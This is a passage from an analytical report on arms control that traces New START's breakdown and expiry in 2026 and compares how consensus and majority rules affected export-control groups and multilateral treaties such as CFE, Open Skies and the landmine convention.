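The two sides could use New START's extension clause only once. After 2021, they could keep the limits legally binding beyond 5 February 2026 only by amending the treaty or concluding another one, and the US Senate would normally have had to approve either by a two-thirds vote.

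## Why did New START break down?

The 2021 extension gave New START five more years, but the two sides never again carried it out in full. Inspections had already stopped during the pandemic. The treaty's commission stopped meeting in autumn 2021, data exchanges ended in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

### From a pandemic pause to expiry

| What stopped | When | How |
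|---|---|---|
| Inspections | March 2020 | Both governments paused them because of the pandemic |
| Commission meetings | October 2021 | The BCC held its last session |
| Russian data and notifications | February 2023 | Russia suspended its participation |
| American notifications and flight-test data | June 2023 | The United States responded in kind |
| Legal limits | 5 February 2026 | The treaty expired |

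The pause in inspections turned into a dispute in August 2022, when Russia refused to let inspectors return. According to PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections*, this was a protest against American support for Ukraine. Russia's stated reason was that its own inspectors lacked equal access to American sites. According to Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, the two governments arranged to discuss the problem in the BCC in Cairo that November, but Russia postponed the meeting a day before, citing a decision made "at the political level". The Protocol required the commission to meet within 45 days of the date requested, but Russia would not set a new date.

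On 31 January 2023 the US State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russia as complying with the treaty. On 21 February President Putin announced that Russia would suspend its participation, though Reuters noted that he did not formally withdraw. Russia then stopped sending data, notifications and flight-test information.

The United States took its main countermeasures on 1 June, when it stopped telling Russia the location and condition of its missiles and launchers and withheld flight-test data. The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called Russia's suspension legally invalid, which meant that Russia was still bound by the treaty and was violating it. International law allows a state to suspend some of its own obligations in response to another state's breach. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *US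 freezes cooperation with Russia under nuclear arms treaty, which Moscow suspended* (2023), the State Department said its measures were proportionate and reversible, so the United States could resume sharing the data if Russia did.

Russia did not resume its participation in New START. On 22 September 2025, less than five months before the treaty expired, Putin proposed that both countries informally keep to its central limits for a year after expiry, without verification. President Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but on 4 February 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said it had received no formal reply (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The news site Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal six-month understanding. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed those discussions, but American officials did not.

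On the day the treaty expired, Trump wrote that "rather than extend New START", American experts should work on a better treaty. Putin had offered to keep the treaty's numerical limits, not to extend the treaty itself, which its terms no longer allowed. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, writes that Trump "turned down" the offer. That fairly describes the result, although no formal refusal is on record.

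### The American and Russian accounts

In the American account, Russia broke the treaty. It refused inspections to which the United States was entitled, called off the meeting that might have settled its complaint, and then claimed a right to suspend the treaty. New START provided for withdrawal but not suspension.

The Trump administration also argued that the treaty had become a bad deal. The day after it expired, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that Russia's larger stock of short-range nuclear weapons put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". He wanted future talks to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal.

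Russia argued that the United States could not expect normal cooperation on nuclear weapons while arming Ukraine. The deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, warned in January 2023 that New START "may well fall victim to this", according to the Washington Examiner's *Russia blocks US arms control inspectors in blow to milestone treaty*. When Russia suspended the treaty, its conditions were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that future arms control talks include Britain and France. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes Ryabkov's wider complaint about "compartmentalization", meaning that the Americans picked the issues that interested them and pushed aside those that mattered to Russia. Russia also had an older, unresolved grievance about how the United States had converted submarine launchers and bombers.

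The American account is stronger on compliance. The right to inspect did not depend on good relations. Russia's complaint about access may have been genuine, but the Cairo meeting was meant to deal with it, and Russia's refusal to attend suggests that access was not the main obstacle.

The American account is weaker on the wider question of who tied arms control to the war. After the invasion, the United States itself broke off a separate strategic stability dialogue, in which the two sides had met three times under President Biden, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Only in June 2023 did Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, offer talks without preconditions. By then Russia was the one linking arms control to the war. The American account also barely covers the treaty's last months, when Russia offered to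 keep the limits and the United States did not formally answer.

### What each cause explains

The war in Ukraine is the main reason verification never resumed. Russia said so, and the timing is consistent with that, since Russia refused inspections six months after the invasion and suspended the treaty three days before its first anniversary. But the war does not explain why the two sides failed to agree on informal limits in 2026, because Russia offered them while it was still fighting.

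Because New START had a fixed end date, its limits would lapse if nobody acted. If the treaty had been of unlimited duration, it would have remained law in February 2026, even with Russia's participation suspended, and Trump would have had to announce and justify a withdrawal. That would have made leaving only slightly harder, since the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had no end date. The end date also did not stop the two presidents from promising to keep respecting New START's limits.

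China's growing arsenal made another treaty with Russia alone less attractive to the United States. The peace research institute SIPRI estimated that in January 2026 Russia had about 5,420 warheads, the United States 5,042 and China 620, according to AMAC's *Trump, Xi, Putin Hold First Nuclear Summit Amid Global Tensions*. The American and Russian totals include retired weapons awaiting dismantlement. China has been adding about 100 warheads a year since 2023 (Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START*). At that pace, its whole stockpile would reach 1,550, the number New START let each side deploy, in about nine years:

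(1,550 − 620) / 100 = 9.3

This is a reason for the United States to avoid a long cap that ignores China, but a poor reason to reject a one-year pledge, because China might add only another 100 warheads in that time. Trump said in January 2026 that he would like China in a new treaty but "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese."

DiNanno's complaints about weapons outside the treaty were serious, but New START had never covered short-range weapons, and Putin had announced his nuclear-powered cruise missile and underwater drone in 2018. The United States knew all this when it extended the treaty in 2021. These gaps did not stop the treaty from working, but they help to explain why nobody negotiated a successor, since each side wanted to limit the weapons the other most wanted to keep.

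American policy best explains why there was not even an informal arrangement in February 2026. Kimball, whose organisation campaigns for arms control, says Trump let the treaty expire without any attempt to negotiate a follow-on deal. The reported talks in Abu Dhabi suggest this is slightly too strong, though talks held in the treaty's last days were very unlikely to produce a new one. The Federation of American Scientists also points to funding cuts at the State Department and other agencies that would have had to prepare an agreement.

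American doubts about the limits predated Trump's return, however. In 2023 members of the House Armed Services Committee called the five-year extension "naive", and a bipartisan commission recommended a broad range of options for expanding the arsenal. In June 2024 a Biden official said that the United States might need to deploy more warheads in the coming years if its adversaries' arsenals kept growing, but Biden left that decision to his successor.

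### Would the treaty have lapsed without the war?

New START would have expired on the same day even without the war, because the two sides had used its only extension. The war could only have affected whether something replaced it.

Without the war there would have been enough time for a new treaty. New START took 12 months to negotiate and another ten to ratify. At the start of 2022 the two governments had just over four years left before the treaty expired, and they were already holding a strategic stability dialogue that might have produced a successor.

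New START had already come within two days of lapsing in 2021, a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the disputes over short-range weapons and missile defence were even older. START I had also lapsed before its replacement was ready, although both presidents wanted one, and inspections stopped for more than a year. A successor to New START would have needed agreement on harder subjects and then 67 votes in a Senate that was increasingly worried about China.

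Even if Russia had not invaded Ukraine, therefore, New START would more likely than not have expired in February 2026 with no new treaty in force. But inspections could have resumed in 2022 once the two sides had settled the travel problems, and two governments that were still exchanging data every day would probably have found it much easier to agree on an informal extension. The war's clearest effect was the loss of verification, while its effect on the chances of a new treaty is guesswork.

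### Why one party was enough to stop the system

Each American notification gave Russia useful information and reduced American secrecy. The United States accepted this because Russia sent the same kind of information back. After February 2023 the United States was still giving up secrecy but receiving nothing in return, so it had little reason to continue. Withholding its own data was also a way to put pressure on Russia, but this could work only if Russia wanted the data enough to resume the exchange, and evidently it did not.

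One departure does less damage to an exchange with many members. Suppose that every member of a group of n states reports to all the others, and one member stops. Each remaining member used to receive n − 1 reports and now receives n − 2, so the share that survives is:

(n − 2) / (n − 1)

If one member leaves a group of 42, such as Wassenaar, each remaining member keeps 40 of its 41 exchange partners, or 98%, whereas the remaining party to a bilateral treaty keeps none. This calculation overstates the larger group's resilience, because some members' reports matter much more than others'. If 41 states exchange information mainly to monitor the 42nd, its departure removes most of the value of the exchange, though the remaining members can still exchange information with one another.

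New START also had no staff of its own. Each country's officials inspected the other's bases. The OPCW employs its own inspectors, so a quarrel between two members does not end inspections in other countries. The BCC, the treaty's commission, consisted only of the two countries' delegations. When the United States called the suspension illegal and Russia disagreed, the dispute would naturally have gone to the BCC, but Russia was refusing to schedule its meetings.

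### The limits that both sides mostly kept

Neither side started building up as soon as the inspections and data exchanges stopped. In June 2023, Sullivan said the United States was still observing the central limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. The United States was also still publishing its warhead totals at that time. Successive State Department reports found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits. The report on 2024 said Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it "by a small number" at times.

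The American assessment relied on satellites and other intelligence, without anyone on the ground. These methods can count silos, submarines and bombers quite well, but they can count the warheads inside a missile much less reliably. *New START's Uncertain Future*, from Deep Cuts, warned that each side's confidence in the warhead limit would therefore fade over time. The phrase "may have exceeded" reflects this uncertainty, and inspections would have given the Americans a better chance of resolving it.

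The limits outlasted the data exchange because states had less reason to break them. A state saves some trouble by no longer sending notifications, and it loses little if it has already stopped caring about the replies. Adding hundreds of warheads costs money, and the state should expect its rival to do the same. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many warheads each side could add from those it already has in storage.

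| Where the warheads would go | United States could add | Russia could add |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | About 400 | About 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds |

Loading bombers would take days or weeks, while loading submarines would take many months because each has to return to port in turn. The federation considers the American figure for submarines realistic. Filling every missile would add 800 to 900 warheads but would leave commanders with fewer options for using them. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals might nearly double, which the federation thinks highly unlikely.

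The threat of a matching build-up outlasted the treaty. On 11 February 2026 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia was still respecting the limits and would do so "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. He expected the United States to respect them for the foreseeable future. American officials made no similar promise when the treaty expired. DiNanno said the United States had weapons in storage that it could deploy if the president ordered it, and Congress had already set aside $62 million to reopen converted missile tubes on submarines from March 2026. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, told senators that if the United States began to expand, Russia could quickly pull ahead in loading warheads.

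New START had broken down by the definition used here, because it no longer bound either country and had no successor. Lavrov's promise may still affect what Russia deploys, but Russia can drop it without notice, and the United States has no right to carry out inspections to check whether Russia is keeping it.

### Agreements that survived

The United States and Russia also have older agreements to prevent accidental war. Under them, each country tells the other before it launches a long-range ballistic missile or holds a major nuclear exercise. Both staff nuclear risk reduction centres around the clock to pass messages. On 11 September 2001, the United States used its centre to assure the Kremlin that its heightened alert was not aimed at Russia. *From declaration to feasibility*, a European Council on Foreign Relations paper written after the Shenzhen summit, reports that the two countries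 still carry out a range of these Cold War measures.

These agreements were legally separate from New START, so Russia could suspend the treaty without affecting them. They also require much less than the treaty. A launch notification reveals little about a country's forces, and it helps the sender by making others less likely to mistake its test for an attack, even if the other side sends no notifications in return. China has no such agreement with the United States, but it notified the Americans and others before two missile tests in the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026, while still rejecting calls to make such notices an obligation.

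The surviving agreements reduce the danger that a routine test or exercise will start a war, but they do not limit any country's arsenal. A country can double its warheads while correctly giving notice of every launch.

### The attempt to include China

The first Trump administration tried to bring China into nuclear talks in 2020 and failed. American and Chinese officials met for talks in November 2023, but China did not continue them, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. After New START expired, the United States proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, replied on 6 February that China would not take part in disarmament negotiations "at this stage". He said that the United States and Russia had a special responsibility to cut their arsenals first, and he urged the United States to accept Putin's offer.

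China's position is easy to understand from the sizes of the three arsenals. A cap that froze them at their present size would leave the United States and Russia with more than eight times as many warheads as China. A common ceiling at New START's level would let China more than double its arsenal, which the United States wants to prevent. A third possibility is to limit only missiles and bombers. ECFR cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China is unlikely to deploy more than 700 of these even if it fills all its launchers, so China might accept a voluntary ceiling of 700. But this would be largely because the ceiling would require so little change from China, and it would still not limit the number of warheads on each missile.

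In addition to the demands to include China, Russia wants Britain and France to join the negotiations. Both have been reluctant because their arsenals are small. If all three countries joined, the negotiations would grow from two parties to five, with a wider range of aims and three more governments able to refuse an agreement.

The five already have a forum, the P5 process, where officials have occasionally discussed nuclear policy since 2010. They met again in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), and none had published the results by November. American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* in September that they had been talking quietly with China about its arsenal and an alleged Chinese nuclear test in 2020. CNN then reported that China had proposed mutual visits to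 nuclear weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied it.

### The Shenzhen summit

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met for about 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China, in the first summit of the three countries' leaders. The last of the four points in their statement, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), concerns nuclear weapons. The presidents repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no limits, dates or agenda. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration was not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

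The sentence about nuclear war goes back to Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985. All five powers in the P5 process endorsed it in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine weeks later and, later that year, stopped American inspectors from returning, so repeating the sentence is weak evidence of what the three will do. Kimball points out that the 2022 statement went further by also naming a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal.

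The Eurasia Review article is more hopeful. It argues that a channel with no set date offers little, but that in February there was no channel at all. This overlooks the P5 process, which already included all three countries, though it has never brought their leaders together. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three to communicate in a crisis. These measures would be useful even without an agreement on reductions.

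Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, but it is too early to call this a concession. Trump told Fox News that same morning that when he asks China to stop building weapons, China asks whether the United States will give up 2,000 of its own.

Russian officials quickly lowered expectations. Ryabkov had said in October that Russia and the United States had no arms control dialogue beyond occasional meetings at other events (RIA Novosti's *У России и США нет диалога по контролю над вооружениями, заявил Рябков* (2026)). On 20 November, the day after the summit, he said there were still no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among the three (Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026)). He added, however, that the leaders' meeting might bring a detailed discussion closer. Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov then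 said that the foreign ministries would follow up on the leaders' discussion, but that no separate three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned yet (Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026), 26 November).

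## Does the decision rule matter, or only the interests of the parties?

Wassenaar and New START differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference caused which outcome. Other agreements allow something closer to a controlled comparison. Four export control groups decide by consensus, but Russia belongs to only three of them. The United States and Russia have also joined both bilateral treaties with each other and treaties with thirty or more parties.

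### The same rule with and without Russia

The Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on chemical and biological items, has almost the same members as Wassenaar. Each has 42 member states, and 40 belong to both. Wassenaar's other two members are Russia and South Africa, and the Australia Group's are Cyprus and Iceland. The European Union also takes part in the Australia Group with full voting rights, so 43 participants can block a decision there, one more than at Wassenaar. If the number of vetoes determined how often a group deadlocks, the Australia Group should deadlock at least as often as Wassenaar.

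Russia also belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which covers missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction.

| Group | Member states | Russia a member? | Chairs and public statements since 2022 | List changes since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | 42, plus the EU | No | Australia always chairs; statement after each plenary | Regular updates, including new items |
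| MTCR | 35 | Yes | No agreed statement in 2022 or 2023; apparently no agreed chair for 2024–25 | Small updates |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 48 | Yes | No agreed statement in 2022 or 2023 | Small updates; three heavy-water processes added in 2023 |
| Wassenaar | 42 | Yes | Chair's statement each year | Updates each year, but several major additions blocked |

Russia's membership has not stopped routine technical work. According to SIPRI, all four groups made incremental updates to their lists in 2024 and again in 2025. The Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on changes in June 2022, four months after the invasion, and updated its dual-use list again in July 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export regulations revised to reflect nuclear group changes* describes the American rule that carried out the 2022 changes. The MTCR may have been slower. The EU's list of November 2025 still relied on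 an MTCR document from March 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

The Australia Group stands out for its ability to add and tighten controls. In 2023 its members added dipropylamine, another ingredient of chemical weapons, to their list. In 2024 they revised the lists in response to what their chair called emerging threats, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Australia Group Updates Export Control Lists, Talks Enforcement* (2024). The chair's statement from the Australia Group (2025) reports further new items. The members have also tightened the control on DNA synthesizers by lowering its threshold from machines that build chains of more than 1,500 bases, the units of genetic code, to those that build chains of more than 500. The EU copied this change into its list in November 2026. The clearest examples of tighter international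 controls in the National Law Review's account of that list are this change and a newly listed ingredient of chemical weapons, both of which come from the Australia Group.

Brockmann (2025) judges in *The Australia Group at 40* that the Australia Group has been the most consistent of the four groups at finding consensus on list changes. This rests on the judgement of a close observer, since no published count of proposals and outcomes allows a direct comparison of success rates.

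The gap is wider on political questions. By the end of 2023, Russia would accept only a handful of states as chairs of the groups it belonged to, and Brazil ended up leading both the MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to Brockmann and Héau, there were enough volunteers, but one or a few members blocked them. The Australia Group has no such dispute over its chair, and its members can criticise Russia directly. Its chair's statement (Australia Group, 2026) expressed concern about alleged Russian involvement in the poisoning of opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

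### What else differs between the groups

The Australia Group has an easier subject than Wassenaar. Almost every state has joined the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, so the group's members share a goal even when they disagree about a particular machine. Wassenaar deals with conventional arms, which its members lawfully make and sell, and with computers and chips of great commercial value.

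The Australia Group also has procedures that give an objector fewer opportunities to block a change. Its licensing and policy officials can usually change a list without further approval from the plenary. Between meetings, its members have sometimes adopted changes by a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless someone objects by a deadline. A hostile member could still object under either procedure, so neither would have stopped Russia from blocking proposals in Wassenaar.

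These differences existed before 2022, however, so the timing of the change is informative. In October 2021 the MTCR held its plenary in Sochi, Russia, with a Russian chair and an opening speech by Sergey Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister who later warned that the war might end New START. The members agreed on a public statement, which Murphy (2021) posted on the group's website. A year later, the same 35 states, with the same rule and subject, could not agree on one. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is by far the most likely reason.

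A second change complicates the comparison for Wassenaar. From 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips much more broadly, which made any common control on chips or the machines that make them more important. That may explain some of the resistance at Wassenaar, and the Australia Group faced no equivalent change. But competition over chips does not explain why groups dealing with missiles and nuclear materials failed to agree on statements and chairs.

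The United States has also become less involved. In March 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings, according to SIPRI. A body can fall behind because its main sponsor stops sending experts, even if no member uses its veto.

The Australia Group does not include Russia, but it is still not especially quick. Brockmann writes that some analysts expected more from such like-minded states, but the group has had no major reform in ten years. Critics blame its slow response to new technology on the consensus rule, a lack of high-level political support, and a schedule of at most two meetings a year.

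The Australia Group, which does not include Russia, has also admitted no members since India joined in 2018, about a month after India joined Wassenaar. The long pause in admissions at Wassenaar may therefore have causes other than Russia. Albania and Montenegro, which are both waiting to join Wassenaar, became formal "adherents" of the Australia Group in 2025. A state can become an adherent without anyone's permission by promising to follow the group's rules, but it gets no vote. Membership still requires consensus.

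Comparing these groups therefore gives good evidence that consensus bodies deadlock on important new controls when a member has opposing aims, and weaker evidence that consensus slows even groups of friendly states.

### The same rivals in larger treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The same rivals also joined two treaties with more parties. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons. The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, let its parties fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to take photographs.

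| Treaty | Parties | Years in force | What broke it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF | 2 at signing | 1988–2019 | The United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile and withdrew | No binding limits |
| CFE | 30 | Since 1992, with Russia taking part for 15 years | Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023 | Exchanges among the other parties until NATO members suspended the treaty in 2023 |
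| Open Skies | 34 | Since 2002 | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 | A treaty in force among 32 states |

The larger membership did not protect the CFE Treaty from the rivalry. Russia stopped taking part in December 2007, but it kept two other treaties with the West, the INF Treaty and START I, and signed New START a little over two years later. Rivalry alone therefore does not decide when agreements end. The CFE Treaty's design was also a problem, because it set equal ceilings for two blocs and one of them, the Warsaw Pact, dissolved in 1991.

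The parties agreed in 1999 on an adapted version with limits for each country. All 30 had to ratify it, but only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine did. NATO members refused to ratify until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, which were also parties to the treaty. Russia cited the failure to ratify as one reason for suspending the original. Because every party had to ratify, many governments could hold up the update, but they did so over a dispute that might also have arisen under a bilateral treaty.

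After 2007 the other 29 parties went on exchanging data with one another. Each kept 28 of its 29 partners, or 97%, by the earlier formula for a group that loses a member. But most NATO members wanted the treaty mainly for information about Russia's army, so they lost much more than 3% of its value. In 2011 they stopped sending Russia their own data, and when Russia formally left in 2023 they suspended the treaty.

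The Open Skies Treaty partly repeated this pattern. Its parties had made more than 1,500 flights when the United States withdrew, citing Russian restrictions on some flights. Russia then asked the remaining members, many of them American allies, to guarantee that they would not pass their photographs to Washington. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left 13 months after the United States. The treaty still lets the remaining 32 states photograph one another's territory, but most of them are on good terms.

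The end of the INF Treaty left even less in place. Russia promised not to deploy the banned missiles in regions where the United States had not done so, but in August 2025 it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by that promise. The United States had also come to object to the treaty's bilateral form, because China was free to build the missiles that the treaty banned for the United States. A larger treaty might have solved that problem, but China was unwilling to join one.

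### Leaving the landmine convention

The 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, had more than 160 parties when Russia's invasion of Ukraine led some of them to reconsider their membership. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia. Their governments argued that they should not deny themselves a defensive weapon that Russia, which had never joined, was using on a large scale. Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay.

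The convention lost five members but remained in force for about 160 states. It survived because, unlike in an exchange of data, a country that has cleared its minefields gets most of the benefit at home, whether or not Poland keeps its own promise. Campaigners fear that the departures will weaken the general taboo on mines, which could make other governments more willing to leave, but no party lost an inspection right or a stream of information. By contrast, many states had little use for the CFE Treaty after Russia left.

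The convention also restricts withdrawal during war, when a state is most tempted to leave. Withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but a state that is at war when that period ends remains bound until the war is over. This rule would have prevented Ukraine from leaving during the war. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the convention, as Russia had done with New START, although the convention has no provision for suspension. Other parties objected, but none could force Ukraine to comply.

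### What larger samples show

Individual treaties make good illustrations, but anyone can choose the ones that suit an argument. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas assembled data on 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945 and found about 200 withdrawals by states, or roughly three a year. They used statistical models to test whether politics inside the departing state, features of the organisation, or relations among states explained the withdrawals.

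States were more likely to leave an organisation when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, when other states had already left, and when it had fewer democracies among its members. Nationalism at home, the popular explanation after Britain voted to leave the European Union, was not the main driver of past withdrawals. Two arms control treaties fit the finding about earlier departures. Russia followed the United States out of Open Skies, and five neighbours left the landmine convention within two months.

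These results suggest that interests explain exit better than institutional design does. They are correlations, though, and withdrawal is only one way for an agreement to fail. The 200 cases do not include governments that stay and block decisions, as Russia does at Wassenaar. They also exclude treaties between two states, because such datasets define an intergovernmental organisation as having at least three members.

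In *What Kills International Organisations?*, Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2021) studied the end of whole organisations since 1815. She found that outside shocks were a leading immediate cause, and that organisations were more likely to succumb if they were new, had few members or lacked a central structure. New START had only two parties and no staff of its own, so it shared the last two features. Her finding therefore offers some support beyond the START cases for the claim that bilateral treaties are fragile, although she studied organisations and New START did not create one.

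In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) ask why rivals make so few arms control deals in the first place. An arms race costs both sides money and often leaves neither better off, so rivals should usually gain from a deal. The main obstacle in their theory is monitoring, which must reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that a rival can use the information against it.

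Suppose a government would gain 4 by cheating undetected and lose 6 if inspectors caught it. If p is the chance of detection, cheating does not pay when:

4 × (1 − p) ≤ 6 × p

This holds when p is at least 0.4. But suppose any inspection that raises p to 0.4 would also show the rival where to aim an attack, and the government will accept only inspections that raise p no higher than 0.3. Then no agreement is possible, regardless of the number of parties or how they vote. A better inspection method could make a deal possible, for example by letting inspectors count covered warheads without seeing their design.

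Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three cases: Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War of 1991, the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and the superpowers' arms competition during the Cold War. They estimate that these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but there are only three, and evidence about what leaders feared is open to interpretation.

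The theory is better at explaining why rivals fail to reach agreements than why they abandon existing ones, but it fits one of Russia's complaints about New START. When Putin suspended the treaty in February 2023, he said that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect such sites. He may not have been sincere, but information about a base is more dangerous to its owner when the base is under attack. The war therefore made inspections riskier for Russia, even though New START's inspection rules had not changed.

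Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) extend the theory in *Dual Use Deception* by considering technologies with both civilian and military uses. Inspectors need to see more if they cannot easily tell the two uses apart, and letting them see more exposes more secrets if the technology is deeply embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. Agreements are least likely where both problems occur. Wassenaar avoids part of this difficulty because its members do not inspect one another, but this means they cannot verify each other's compliance.

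The theory explains less about agreements that need no intrusive monitoring, such as launch notification agreements and the landmine convention, whose parties may have no wish to cheat.

### Why the rule itself is hard to test

Consensus bodies might perform badly because of the consensus rule, or because states choose that rule when they expect serious conflict (a selection problem). Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, argued that states design their institutions to suit the problems they face. One of their conjectures is that governments keep more individual control over decisions when they are less certain about an agreement's consequences.

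Suppose 100 groups of friendly states and 100 groups of rivals each make an agreement. One in ten of the friendly groups' agreements fails, and so does one in two of the rivals', whatever decision rule they use. If most friendly groups choose majority voting and most rivals insist on consensus, a simple comparison of the two rules would show a higher failure rate under consensus, even though the rule has no effect.

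| | Majority voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly groups | 80 agreements, 8 fail | 20 agreements, 2 fail |
| Rival groups | 10 agreements, 5 fail | 90 agreements, 45 fail |
| All groups | 90 agreements, 13 fail (14%) | 110 agreements, 47 fail (43%) |

In the example, the decision rule has no effect, even though consensus appears to triple the failure rate. Switching the rival groups to majority voting would not save any of their agreements.

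Research on treaties faces the same difficulty. States that sign Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter promise not to restrict certain payments abroad, and they tend to keep this promise. Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found that much of the apparent effect of signing came from differences that already existed between signatories and other states. The signatories would probably have avoided such restrictions anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that high compliance may mean only that governments avoided promising anything difficult.

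Governments also choose who joins an agreement. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*, the Australia Group put effectiveness ahead of including every important supplier, while Wassenaar and the MTCR compromised between the two aims by admitting Russia. The Australia Group's better record therefore comes partly from choosing to work among friends. Bilateral treaties may likewise look fragile because of the subjects rivals use them for. The United States and Russia used them for long-range nuclear weapons, which are especially exposed to changes in their relationship.

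The events of 2022 reduce this problem for the export control groups. Wassenaar's founders adopted consensus in 1996, when they hoped that Russia would be a partner, and they cannot have chosen it in anticipation of the war. Agreement became harder after the relationship changed, even though the rule stayed the same. This is stronger evidence than any ranking of consensus bodies against others, but it concerns a change in interests, so it does not show what would have happened under a different rule.

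### How much of the original claim survives

Consensus can lead to gridlock because a single objection is enough to block a control, but whether any member objects depends on its interests. The decision rule therefore makes little difference where members want similar things, as they mostly do in the Australia Group. It matters a great deal where most members want a control and one is determined to stop it. Enough Wassenaar members now control exports of quantum computers to carry a two-thirds vote, so a two-thirds rule might have produced a common control, although Russia could have ignored it.

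Wasil and colleagues' point about adaptability still holds, but in a weaker form. The Australia Group, which does not include Russia, updates its lists but has still gone ten years without a major reform, and 26 of the 30 CFE parties never ratified the treaty's adapted version. A small membership does not guarantee adaptability either, since New START's two parties could rarely agree on anything larger than a technical change.

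Bilateral treaties break down under geopolitical shocks, but multilateral treaties are also vulnerable. The CFE and Open Skies treaties both lost the states that mattered most. A larger membership affects how much remains after such losses, which can be a great deal, as with the landmine convention, or rather little, as with a European arms treaty without Russia.

The evidence is thinnest on whether rivals could accept majority voting on their own weapons, because they have hardly ever agreed to try it.

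## Which rules let an agreement change without everyone's consent?

The United States and Russia both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its other members can outvote either of them on many questions, as they did Russia in 2018. The convention provides several ways to change how it works, and the less a change affects what states have promised, the harder it is for one member to block. The convention's *Article XV Amendments* sets out the procedures for annexes and amendments.

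| Kind of change | What it needs | What a lone objector can do |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on a matter of substance, such as a new task for the staff | Two thirds of the yes and no votes | Vote no and lose |
| Technical change to an annex | A recommendation from the Executive Council and 90 days without an objection, or else a decision on substance by all members | Delay the change and force that decision |
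| Amendment | Yes votes from more than half of all members, no votes against, and ratification by every state that voted yes | Block it |

Even the amendment rule does not require everyone's active consent. With 193 members, 97 yes votes would be enough to adopt an amendment if nobody voted no, and the amendment would bind the other 96 members once those 97 had ratified it.

The annex procedure, which gives no government a veto, lets members change the lists of chemicals and many technical details. They cannot use it for certain confidentiality rules or for the rules on challenge inspections, in which one member demands a search of another that it suspects of cheating. Governments were not willing to give up their veto over the rules for the most intrusive searches of their own territory.

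### The vote of June 2018

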